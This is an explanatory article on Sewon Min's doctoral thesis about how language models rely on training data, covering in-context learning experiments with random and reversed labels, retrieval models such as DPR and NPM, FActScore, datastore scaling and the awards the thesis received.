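# Sewon Min's doctoral thesis "Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models"

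## The thesis, its argument and the awards it won

Sewon Min's *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (2024) is a doctoral dissertation in computer science and engineering at the University of Washington. It examines how language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, use the very large bodies of text they are trained on. Min argues that these models perform new tasks mainly by drawing on patterns in that text, and that future models should also retrieve text from a searchable store when they answer. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Luke Zettlemoyer advised the work and co-chaired the reading committee, whose third member was Noah Smith. The dissertation entered the university's repository on 9 September 2024. Min is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and also does research at the Allen Institute for AI.

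The three main chapters draw on five papers that Min wrote with others. Chapter 2, on how current models work, uses *MetaICL* (2022), by Min, Mike Lewis, Zettlemoyer and Hajishirzi, and *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min, Xinxi Lyu, Ari Holtzman and four colleagues. Chapter 3, on models that look up stored text, uses *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020), by Vladimir Karpukhin, Barlas Oğuz, Min and five colleagues, and *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (2023), by Min, Weijia Shi, Mike Lewis and four colleagues. Chapter 4, on copyright and the rights of people whose text a model uses, draws on *SILO Language Models* (2023), by Min, Suchin Gururangan, Eric Wallace and four colleagues. Min is listed first on all but the 2020 paper. The thesis also briefly mentions fourteen other joint papers.

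### The terms, and a question about restaurants

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, or a missing one. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses unlabelled text. Inference means using the trained model to produce an output, without changing its parameters.

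In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025), Min gave an example of what can go wrong when a model relies only on its parameters. When Min asked ChatGPT, without access to a search engine, which restaurants in Seoul had three Michelin stars, it named Gaon and La Yeon, but one had two stars and the other had closed. It also made up opening hours. Min thought the likely cause was outdated or missing memorised knowledge. A model with access to up-to-date documents could instead find a 2025 article reporting that Seoul has one three-star restaurant, Mingles, and answer from that.

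A collection of this kind is a datastore, a large body of text that a model can search at inference and that people can edit without retraining the model. Min uses the term "nonparametric language model" for a model that combines learned parameters with a datastore. Although such a model has parameters, Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) explain in the journal version of the thesis that "nonparametric" means its complexity grows with the data, whereas an ordinary model has a fixed capacity. Their simplest example is the n-gram model, which is decades old. It predicts the next word from a table of short word sequences in its source text, and it keeps that table for use at inference.

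A model can use a datastore in more than one way. With retrieval augmentation, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so the prompt would contain the article about Mingles as well as the question. A nonparametric softmax uses the datastore when the model makes its prediction. An ordinary model scores the entries of a fixed vocabulary, but a model with this softmax scores words or phrases where they occur in the datastore, so it could give a high score to "Mingles" where the article uses the name.

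One more term carries much of the thesis. In-context learning means performing a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, again with no change to the parameters. The examples are demonstrations, and each pairs an input with a label. Min illustrates this with product reviews: "I love the design" goes with "It is great", a complaint about battery life goes with "It is terrible", and the model must then pick one of those two verdicts for a new review, "Cheaper than an iPod". Formally, given *k* demonstrations with inputs *x* and labels *y*, a new input *x*, and a set *C* of candidate labels, the prediction is the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability:

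$$\arg\max_{c \in C} P(c \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

In-context learning involves no training, despite its name. Min and colleagues use "training" only for methods that adjust parameters, while "learning" can also cover methods that do not.

### The argument

In the experiments behind chapter 2, models did almost as well on classification and multiple-choice tasks when the demonstrations had random labels as when they had correct ones. This gave Min a reason to doubt the belief, widespread when she began this work, that in-context learning lets a model pick up a new ability from the demonstrations. Min concludes that the demonstrations activate patterns the model already learned from its training text. She puts this strongly in the abstract, writing that in-context learning is "almost entirely determined by what [the models] learn from the training data".

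A conventional language model must store every relevant detail in its parameters. Min told ACM that this works well for famous people, whose biographies recur in the training text, but badly for people who seldom appear there, for whom a model tends to produce plausible but false information. The interviewer had asked about a figure from one of Min's talks, that chatbots make factual errors up to 42% of the time when they write biographies. Min links the two halves of the thesis in the overview of chapter 2, writing that the findings on in-context learning "motivated" new models that "explicitly locate the data without memorizing the data". Chapter 3 gives separate evidence that such models perform well, from work on DPR, a neural method for finding passages, and NPM, a model with a nonparametric softmax.

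Min expects models that look text up to answer more accurately, especially on rare facts, and to need fewer parameters because they don't have to memorise everything. Retrieval augmentation was already spreading through industry, but Min told the Allen School, the university's computer science school, in *‘Bold,’ ‘positive’ and ‘unparalleled’* (2025) that developers mostly combine an existing retrieval model with an existing language model without further training. Min argues instead for new architectures and training methods that make better use of the datastore.

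The last step of the argument depends on people being able to edit a datastore. Training blends documents into the model's parameters, which makes it hard to trace or remove the influence of any one document. A datastore keeps each document separate, so someone can replace last year's restaurant guide with this year's, and the model's answers can change without retraining. Developers can also see which passages contributed to a prediction and credit their owners. Min imagines paying owners each time their text contributes. Once an owner withdraws a text from the datastore, the model can no longer retrieve it from there to make predictions.

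Min applies this to a legal problem. Developers commonly train on all the web text they can get, most of it under copyright. European data-protection law also gives people a right to have personal data erased, which is very hard to honour once a model has been trained on the data. To try sorting text by risk, Min and co-authors built a model called SILO. Its parameters are trained only on permissively licensed text, meaning text in the public domain or under a licence that allows free reuse, and copyrighted or otherwise risky text goes into the datastore.

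### Where the thesis says research should go next

The thesis abstract lists efficient scaling, improved factuality and decentralization as aims for the next generation of models. The closing chapter discusses the first two at some length, but the word "decentralization" appears only in the abstract. The chapter's remaining heading is about optimising models for "societal objectives".

Min asks whether enlarging the datastore could be an alternative to enlarging the model. Datastores at the time held a few billion words, often from a single domain such as Wikipedia, while modern models were trained on trillions. Closing that gap means searching trillions of vectors, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of stored text, fast enough to be useful. Min thinks this will take specialists in computer systems, algorithms and databases as well as language researchers. Min also hopes that a model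 that no longer has to memorise could concentrate on reasoning, which here means combining information from different places and applying it to new situations.

A model's response can be factually precise, meaning that what it contains is true, and still leave out most of what the reader needed. Min wants models that handle the trade-off between precision and coverage better, and notes that researchers have hardly settled how to define coverage, let alone improve it. Checking a response is also laborious because it often mixes true and false statements, and each must be verified. Questions with false assumptions pose another difficulty. If asked how much the United Kingdom contributes to the EU's development fund, a model should point out that the country has left the EU.

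Min lists legal compliance, credit for data creators, bias and privacy under societal objectives. The chapter's closest reference to decentralization is a remark about protecting the contents of datastores with techniques such as federated learning, in which a model learns from data held in many places without gathering it in one. Min was more explicit in the ACM interview a year later, and spoke of models that could learn from private data while it stays on its owners' infrastructure.

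### The awards and the journal version

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave Min its first Doctoral Dissertation Award at its 2025 conference. A committee chaired by Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University chose among 29 nominees who had finished their dissertations between September 2022 and August 2024. In the citation, ACL praised the thesis for "key insights" into how large language models behave and what they can do, singled out in-context learning, and said that the findings "have impacted the core of NLP today" (natural language processing). The citation did not mention nonparametric models. ACL's rules also require the nominating adviser to explain how much of the dissertation is the student's own work and what the student contributed to any collaboration, which is relevant here because Min's thesis is made from joint papers.

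This award led to the journal article. ACL states that *Computational Linguistics*, which proposed the prize, publishes an adapted version of each winning dissertation, and ACL lists Min's in volume 51, issue 4. In its *Call for Nominations*, ACL had promised only money, travel costs, a talk and a certificate, so candidates for the inaugural award may not have known about publication when they applied. The dates are consistent with the award leading to the article. News of the prize was out by 30 July 2025, the journal received the manuscript on 18 September, and it accepted a revised version five days later. The action editor was Wei Lu, the journal's editor-in-chief, who also served on the award's organising committee.

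The article has the same title as the thesis, lists Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer as co-authors, and fills pages 1033 to 1118 of the December 2025 issue. The journal's website dates it to 22 January 2026, which is why some references give the later year. The article abridges the thesis and leaves many of the secondary experiments to the original papers. It also changes "I" to "we" and adds a section defining the terms. The argument and the proposals for future research are the same.

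Min received an honorable mention for the 2024 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, which covers all of computer science. Ashish Sharma, also of the University of Washington, won for work on AI and mental health support, and Alexander Kelley received the other honorable mention for a dissertation on pseudorandomness. In its profile of Min, ACM wrote that the thesis greatly improved the understanding of how large language models work and provided a roadmap for building the next generation.

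Min received another honorable mention for the 2024 dissertation award that ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence (SIGAI) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) give jointly. Shunyu Yao of Princeton won the award for a dissertation on language agents, and Frederik Kunstner of the University of British Columbia was the other runner-up. This citation covers both halves of Min's thesis. ACM SIGAI recognised "pioneering work on the science and engineering of language models", citing both the better understanding of in-context learning and the design of nonparametric models for improved retrieval.

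The thesis also won the Allen School's William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award, which is named for a late graduate student of the school and recognizes dissertations of exceptional merit. Sharma received one as well. Min's thesis also won the 2024 Innovation in Technology Award from the Western Association of Graduate Schools (WAGS) and ProQuest, which goes to research that tackles a major problem in an inventive way with new technology. These are the prizes' general criteria, not assessments of Min's work in particular. The University of Washington's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* calls the thesis "groundbreaking" in reporting the WAGS/ProQuest award, but Min is the university's own graduate.

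Hajishirzi's praise needs the same care, because she was Min's co-adviser and co-wrote four of the five papers. She said in the Allen School's article that the thesis takes on "bold, impactful and challenging problems that many researchers shy away from". The committees' citations are more independent, but they are only a sentence or two long and do not examine any experiment. Technical criticism comes from other researchers, who had begun testing the random-label result well before Min finished. Chapter 2 of the thesis ends with a discussion of their work.

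## What examples in a prompt do for a language model

The random-label result comes from experiments that changed one part of a prompt at a time and measured how far the scores fell. Min illustrates them with sentences from financial news that are positive, neutral or negative. One demonstration pairs "Circulation revenue has increased by 5% in Finland" with "positive", and another "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" with "neutral". The model must then label a new sentence, "The acquisition will have an immediate positive impact". It picks the label *c* with the highest *P*(*c* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*). The baseline removes the demonstrations and uses *P*(*c* | *x*). The other versions of the prompt keep some features of the demonstrations and drop others.

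| Version | Text in the two demonstrations | Labels | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | The two financial sentences | positive, neutral | Nothing |
| Random labels | The two financial sentences | neutral, negative | Correct pairing |
| Unrelated text | A note on a colour lithograph, a remark on cannabis marketing | neutral, negative | Correct pairing, relevant text |
| Random English words | The two financial sentences | unanimity, wave | Correct pairing, real labels |
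| No labels | The two financial sentences | none | Labels, and so the paired format |
| Labels only | none | positive, neutral | Text, and so the paired format |

### The 2022 experiments

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared these prompts on six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, which they took to have 175 billion. They used each model in two ways and counted the results as 12 models. The direct method is the formula above. The channel method turns it round, so that each label comes before its text and the model scores how probable the new text is after each candidate label:

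$$\arg\max_{c \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, c)$$

The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Because of limited resources, the team tested GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model on only six datasets, so the evidence on the largest models was thin even then. All six models tested are now several generations old.

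Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 1.7 points of accuracy in multiple choice and 2.6 points in classification, where the team used macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Prompts with randomly labeled examples still did clearly better than prompts without examples, so little of the benefit came from correct labels.

A random label is sometimes right, half the time when there are two possible labels, so the team also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations. Results also varied between datasets. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on the financial-news dataset in the worked example.

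Some of the small losses from wrong labels are weaker evidence than they appear. With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels could not make their results much worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give these results less weight.

Other parts of the prompt mattered more in tests on nine of the datasets, using GPT-J and a model called MetaICL. Replacing the sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in every case except MetaICL with the direct method. The team thinks this is probably because relevant text brings the task closer to the ordinary text prediction of pre-training.

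Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method. Seeing the available labels helps in the direct method because the model has to produce the label, whereas in the channel method the label is already in the prompt.

Prompts with no labels, or with labels only, did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, and sometimes worse. But prompts that kept the text and label pairs retained much of the benefit, even when half of each pair was irrelevant. With random sentences and randomly assigned labels, MetaICL under the direct method kept 95% of the gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. With real sentences and random English words as labels, the channel method kept between 75% and 87% of the gain. Seeing several pairs probably leads the model to complete the new one in the same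 form.

Later work extended this to demonstrations that include written reasoning. Min describes experiments from a 2023 paper with Boshi Wang and others in which the reasoning was faulty but relevant to the question and sensibly ordered. Models kept 81–91% of their accuracy in arithmetic and 87–98% on questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy fell sharply when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) used reasoning from a different problem.

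### MetaICL

Before the random-label study, Min had worked on making models better at in-context learning. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *MetaICL*, took GPT-2 Large and trained it further on many tasks in the form of prompts with demonstrations. Each training step went as follows:

1. Pick one of the training tasks at random.
2. Draw *k* + 1 labelled examples from it, with *k* usually 16.
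3. Put the first *k* examples in the prompt with their labels, add the last input without its label, and adjust the parameters to make the correct last label more probable.

In symbols, the third step increases

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

At inference, the model receives *k* examples of a task it was not trained on. The team collected 142 tasks and divided them between training and testing in seven ways. One division used 61 datasets with at least 10,000 examples each for training and 26 smaller ones for testing. The average score rose from 38.2 with ordinary in-context learning to 43.3 with MetaICL, and from 43.1 to 49.1 when both used the channel method. Training took four and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

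The 49.1 was also slightly above the 48.6 that GPT-J, a model nearly eight times larger, scored without this training. But GPT-J led by about five points on question answering when MetaICL had not been trained on any question-answering tasks. Variety in the training tasks helped a good deal. With the direct method, MetaICL scored 45.6 after training on 13 varied tasks and 38.8 after training on 13 similar ones.

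Although MetaICL was trained on demonstrations, it used their labels less than the other models in the 2022 study did. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, the smallest drops of any model. Min, Lyu and colleagues suggest that this training leads the model to rely on whatever is easiest to exploit, and that the format and the set of possible labels are easier to exploit than the relation between each text and its label. Their hypothesis is plausible because the training tasks kept the original datasets' label words, such as "positive" and "negative", so a model could often find the right answer from the ordinary meaning of the words.

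According to Min, Iyer and colleagues (2022) reported that adding MetaICL could lower performance when a model has to write free text, and that its benefits were largely confined to classification and multiple choice. They suspected that models became too closely fitted to the format of the examples. Min thinks this is likely because it agrees with the finding about easy cues, but adds that the two teams used different models, training data and tests. MetaICL's own experiments included no free writing, so they don't show whether the method lowers performance there.

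Google nevertheless used the method in training Flan-PaLM, and the developers of Tulu 2, an open model, used it too. Min concedes that in-context learning may matter less than it did, because a large model often needs only a plain instruction, which is easier to write than a set of examples.

### Do correct labels matter after all?

Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages had hidden large differences between datasets. They tested 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, which implies a loss of about 31 points when every label is wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The model often performed poorly anyway on the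 datasets where labels made little difference.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in method. Kim's team mainly used the direct method and measured plain accuracy, which depends heavily on the most common label when a dataset is unbalanced. They found smaller effects with the channel method and with calibration, which corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain label words.

Min replies that random labels greatly reduce accuracy only in some combinations of settings, such as a prompt with neither a template nor calibration. Accuracy falls little in the settings that give the best results, so Min maintains that correct labels are not essential. This answer is good guidance for writing prompts but a weaker account of what models do with demonstrations. An 80-point difference means accuracy with wrong labels was at most 20%, so something in those demonstrations must have changed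 the predictions. The cause may have been how often each label appeared, since Min, Lyu and colleagues found smaller losses when they drew random labels in their true proportions.

Reversing every label is a harder test. If all the positive reviews are labelled "negative" and all the negative ones "positive", the examples follow a consistent rule that contradicts the words' usual meanings. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) marked the answers against the original labels, so a model that ignored the reversal would keep its accuracy and one that applied it perfectly would get nearly everything wrong. The accuracy of small models changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They concluded that the ability to override the usual meanings emerges as models grow.

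Min doubts that size is the cause. Even the largest version of GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, as did OpenAI's instruction-tuned models up to text-davinci-001. (The thesis text gives 001 as the model that did follow reversed labels, but the caption of its figure shows it was 002.) Min thinks the likelier explanation is some unknown variant of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

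Min's reply uses only the results for GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned relatives, but the same paper's results for Google's PaLM count against it. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM in three sizes that shared the same training data and method. Without instruction tuning, accuracy under reversed labels fell as low as 31%. The instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance, so tuning made these models less likely to follow the new rule. Min's claim that size is not the whole explanation is better supported. Wei and colleagues classed even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which comes close to assuming their conclusion.

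They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no useful meaning, so the model could do the task only by working out the rule from the examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. On several easier datasets, including the financial news, even small models did better than chance. Min writes of these results that plain language models stay near chance at every size, but the PaLM figures do not support this.

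In a second paper from 2023, which the thesis also discusses, Wei and colleagues trained models the same way as MetaICL but gave the tasks labels like "foo" and "bar". The models became better at using unrelated labels and reversed ones. This supports Min's explanation of why MetaICL ignored the pairings, because training with labels that gave no clue to the task made models rely more on the pairings.

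### Later tests of reversed labels

Researchers have since repeated the test on open models, with mixed results. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama and Falcon models and found that they usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even when given the most demonstrations tried.

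In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. With eight reversed examples, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the reversed answer 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. These rates are close to chance, similar to GPT-3's results. The examples disrupted the model's usual answers without getting it to apply the new rule.

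Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. That conclusion may depend on having stopped at eight examples. One example with a reversed label lowered scores on the film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40, so the effect grew as examples were added. Wei and colleagues had used 16 examples for each label.

Another of Krishna Kumar's results fits Min's account well. Llama 3.1 had to decide whether pairs of questions from the website Quora had the same meaning. It scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with correctly labeled ones, and 71.6% with every label reversed. Most of the improvement on this dataset must therefore have come from something other than correct labels.

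*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives a different picture of small models. It covers designs other than the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All the models in its reversed-label experiment learned the new associations on one group of tasks, which the paper calls contextual knowledge understanding. They included Mamba 2 and Zamba 2 models with only 1.3 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, so the kind of task must matter as well as the size of the model.

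The question remains open for the strongest models of 2026 and for prompts with hundreds of examples. Krishna Kumar tested models of at most 12 billion parameters and prompts of at most eight demonstrations, far short of both.

### Two senses of learning

Min distinguishes a strict sense of learning from a broad one. In the strict sense, a model learns from demonstrations only if it picks up the relation they show between inputs and labels. In the broad sense, a model learns if it adapts to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format, and predicts more accurately as a result. Min says the 2022 findings suggest models do not learn new tasks in the strict sense, but that they do learn in the broad one.

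The abstract drops this distinction when it calls in-context learning "almost entirely determined" by what models learn from their training data. That claim is hard to defend in the broad sense, even on Min's own evidence, because changing the text or label words in the demonstrations could move scores by as much as 16 points. It fits most of the 2022 results in the strict sense, but text-davinci-002 and PaLM did learn reversed rules from their prompts.

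The random-label experiment could not have settled the strict question by itself, because it shows only that a model can often do without correct labels when the task is familiar and the label words have their usual meaning. The model might still be able to use labels when it needs them. Min predicted that in-context learning may not work in that case, when the model has not already learned the task's rule in pre-training. The "foo" and "bar" results count against this prediction, as does Wei and colleagues' finding that sufficiently large models could learn a linear classification task in which the inputs are lists of numbers and the labels again mean nothing.

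The abstract's phrase could still be true in another way. A model's parameters do not change during in-context learning, so any ability to pick up a new rule from a prompt must come from training. In Wei and colleagues' second paper, for example, models improved at this after training designed for it. But if the phrase means only that, it is compatible with the belief Min set out to challenge, that models can acquire new abilities from demonstrations. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer kept the wording in the journal version, along with the same replies to Kim and Wei. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that on familiar tasks demonstrations help mostly by showing a model the kind of text and answer involved. That claim is enough to motivate the models with datastores that Min turns to next.

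## Language models that look text up in a datastore

A datastore helps only if a model can find the right text in it and use it. Retrieval augmentation uses one network to find the text and another to use it, while a nonparametric softmax does both with a single model. The query "Where is the church called Hagios Demetrios?" works for both designs.

### Dense Passage Retrieval

When Karpukhin, Oğuz, Min and colleagues built Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) in 2020, most question-answering systems found passages by keyword search. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, so it can miss a passage that answers the question in different words. DPR instead uses a neural network to compute a vector for each text, then compares the vectors, which tend to be similar when two texts are about the same thing.

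The datastore was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words. DPR has two encoders, both built on an earlier language model called BERT. The passage encoder, *E*ₚ, turns every passage into a vector of 768 numbers in advance. The question encoder, *E*_Q, does the same for a question when it arrives. The score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

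$$\text{sim}(q, p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

The system encodes the question about the church and retrieves up to 100 passages with the highest scores. One of them should be the passage that calls Saint Demetrius "the patron saint of Thessaloniki". Another network, the reader, picks the most promising passage and marks the words in it most likely to be the answer. Later systems often replaced the reader with a model that takes the passages as input and writes an answer.

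Each training example had a question, one relevant passage *p*⁺ and several irrelevant passages *p*⁻. The loss, which training tries to make small, was

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q, p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q, p^+)} + \sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(q, p^-_j)}}$$

Suppose the relevant passage scores 3 and two irrelevant ones score 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the relevant passage has a share of 20.1/23.8, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the first two scores were swapped, the relevant passage's share would be 0.11 and the loss 2.17.

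Training handles questions in batches, so the irrelevant passages add almost no computation. In a batch of *B* questions, the passage that answers one question serves as an irrelevant passage for all the others. The encoders process only 2*B* texts, and multiplying the two sets of vectors gives *B*² scores. For each question, the best version of DPR also added one passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. This trained the encoders to give low scores to passages that merely repeat the question's words.

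On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system gave exactly the reference answer 41.5% of the time with DPR and 32.6% with BM25. The DPR version also scored slightly higher than REALM, which needed computationally heavy extra pre-training. DPR did better than BM25 on four of the five datasets, but on SQuAD it scored 29.8% against BM25's 38.1%. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a paragraph, so they probably reused its wording, which suits keyword search. Compared with DPR alone, combining the two methods raised the SQuAD score to 36.7% but lowered the Natural Questions score to 39.0%.

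Min and others used EfficientQA, a 2020 competition, to test whether a large enough model could hold all this knowledge in its parameters, as some researchers thought at the time. The competition had one track for systems of any size, two with size limits, and one for the smallest system to reach 25% accuracy. The top entry in every track used retrieval. Even the winner of the last track, at about 29 megabytes, searched a stored collection of questions and answers.

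### NPM and the blank to fill

A retrieval-augmented model that writes its own answer still has to build it from a fixed vocabulary. "Thessaloniki" takes four tokens, and a model that has seldom met the name may be reluctant to produce them even with the right passage in front of it. (DPR's own reader avoids this problem, since it copies words from the passage.) Min, Shi and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, removed the fixed vocabulary altogether. Their model, NPM, fills a blank with a phrase from a reference corpus, which is its datastore. For "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___" it works as follows:

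1. In advance, the encoder computes a vector for every token in the corpus, taking the surrounding text into account.
2. Two markers replace the blank, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for its end. The encoder computes a vector for each.
3. A search finds the corpus tokens whose vectors best match the start marker and, separately, the end marker. Here they are the first and last tokens of "Thessaloniki" in the sentence about its patron saint.
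4. NPM adds up the scores of all the places where the same phrase occurs and returns the phrase with the highest total.

In symbols, with *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ for the tokens at the two ends of a phrase, NPM returns

$$\arg\max_{v} \sum_{i \le j} \mathbb{1}[v = c_{i:j}] \left( e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}^{\text{start}}, \mathbf{c}_i)} + e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}^{\text{end}}, \mathbf{c}_j)} \right)$$

where sim is again a dot product, scaled down by the square root of the vector's length. The phrase can be of any length, and NPM need not have seen it in training. Asked for the Korean name of the Banpo Bridge in Seoul, it can copy 반포대교, which is 12 tokens long, from an English article, because the surrounding words are enough to locate it.

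Comparing the blank with every phrase in the corpus at each training step would take far too much computation, so NPM uses the other texts in the current batch instead. Training hides a phrase only if it also occurs in another of those texts. If the hidden phrase is "the Seattle Seahawks", the loss pulls the start marker's vector towards "the" in the other copy of the phrase, pulls the end marker's towards "Seahawks", and pushes both away from the remaining tokens. This is the same loss as DPR's, except that several answers can be right. Batches also group texts from the same document, so the model could easily confuse the wrong candidates with the right one.

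NPM has 354 million parameters, and the team tested it on 16 tasks without any task-specific training. On the nine classification tasks it averaged 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for RoBERTa, the model it was built from, and 69.5% for GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger. In one example, NPM was given a review containing "cheaper than an iPod" and retrieved a review of a "cheap awesome gaming headset". For a review containing "cheap construction", it retrieved one of an item that arrived broken. RoBERTa classified both input reviews as positive.

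The other seven tasks required recalling facts or translating names. NPM beat GPT-3 on two fact-completion datasets, whether or not GPT-3 was given retrieved passages. On three other datasets, it beat models up to 37 times its size. Its clearest win was in translating names into non-Latin scripts, where it scored 52.4%. OPT, an English model with 13 billion parameters, scored 24.6% with retrieved passages.

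One limitation of these comparisons is that they used the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. A more serious one is that NPM's results on the fact tasks depended on BM25, a keyword search method that first narrowed Wikipedia to three passages, from which NPM then chose a phrase. Without that step, its score on T-REx, a fact-completion set, fell from 34.5% to 16.1%. The design's main attraction is that it can draw on far more text than fits in a prompt, but on these tasks it drew on three passages, while the competing retrieval-augmented models read up to five.

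NPM also had no advantage in updating. When the team replaced a 2019 copy of Wikipedia with a 2022 one, NPM's accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 2.9% to 17.5%, while that of a retrieval-augmented model about twice its size rose from 3.0% to 20.1%. NPM was still better on rare names, but it could only fill in blanks and could not readily write a paragraph.

### Checking a biography fact by fact

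*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a long response is true. The researchers asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and a second group checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies a system actually wrote.

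ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5% (rounded to 58% and 72% in the thesis). The error rate of up to 42% mentioned in Min's ACM interview appears to be 100% minus ChatGPT's score. However, about 10 of those 42 points were statements that the annotators had marked irrelevant, mostly because they built on an earlier false statement.

Min uses the two scores as evidence for retrieval. They are suggestive, but the two commercial products may have differed in more than search. Search did seem to help with obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, while PerplexityAI's fell by about half. Still, a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%, and PerplexityAI introduced errors of its own, such as changing one baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher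 of the Year".

FActScore does not penalize omissions, so a system can raise its score by writing shorter biographies or by declining to answer, as ChatGPT did 14% of the time. It also gives every fact equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. Checking by hand cost about $4 a biography, and the team built an automatic version that estimated a system's score with an error below 2%. The method is still used, but the original scores are for systems from early 2023.

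### Larger datastores

Min proposed enlarging the datastore as an alternative to enlarging the model. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024), which Min co-authored, tested this idea. Their datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. For each question, the system retrieves three passages of up to 256 words and places them in the prompt.

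With MassiveDS, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on trivia questions, overtaking the 13-billion-parameter version used without a datastore. Its score kept rising as the datastore grew. On Natural Questions, however, the full datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens did no better than Wikipedia alone, probably because the answers came from Wikipedia. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and the smaller model did not catch up with the larger one. A bigger datastore could therefore replace some parameters when the task was to recall a fact, but much less when it required reasoning.

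Searching MassiveDS quickly would need more than 12 terabytes of memory. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, including Min, 2025) introduced a smaller datastore called CompactDS. The team cut the web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion by removing low-quality pages, then added sources such as textbooks, mathematics and academic papers, for a total of 380 billion words. A compressed index in 456 gigabytes of memory first finds up to 1,000 candidates, and a stronger encoder then re-ranks them using full vectors stored on disk.

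An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and gained 9 points on competition mathematics. A 70-billion-parameter Llama gained about 8 and 5 points on the same tests, but its scores fell in all three subjects of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The abstract's claim of consistent improvement on every benchmark at every model size is therefore too strong. CompactDS beat Google Search by about 4 points on average with the 8-billion-parameter model, but the two roughly tied when the team used QwQ, a stronger reasoning model.

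Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much the model could gain from better selection of passages. They used the correct answers to pick the three most useful of 100 retrieved passages. This raised the small model's average on three of the benchmarks from 63.0% to 71.2%, slightly above that of the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. Some of these passages may have led the model to the answer without supporting it, but the size of the gain suggests that the datastore often held useful text that the search ranked too low.

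### Retrieving reasoning instead of facts

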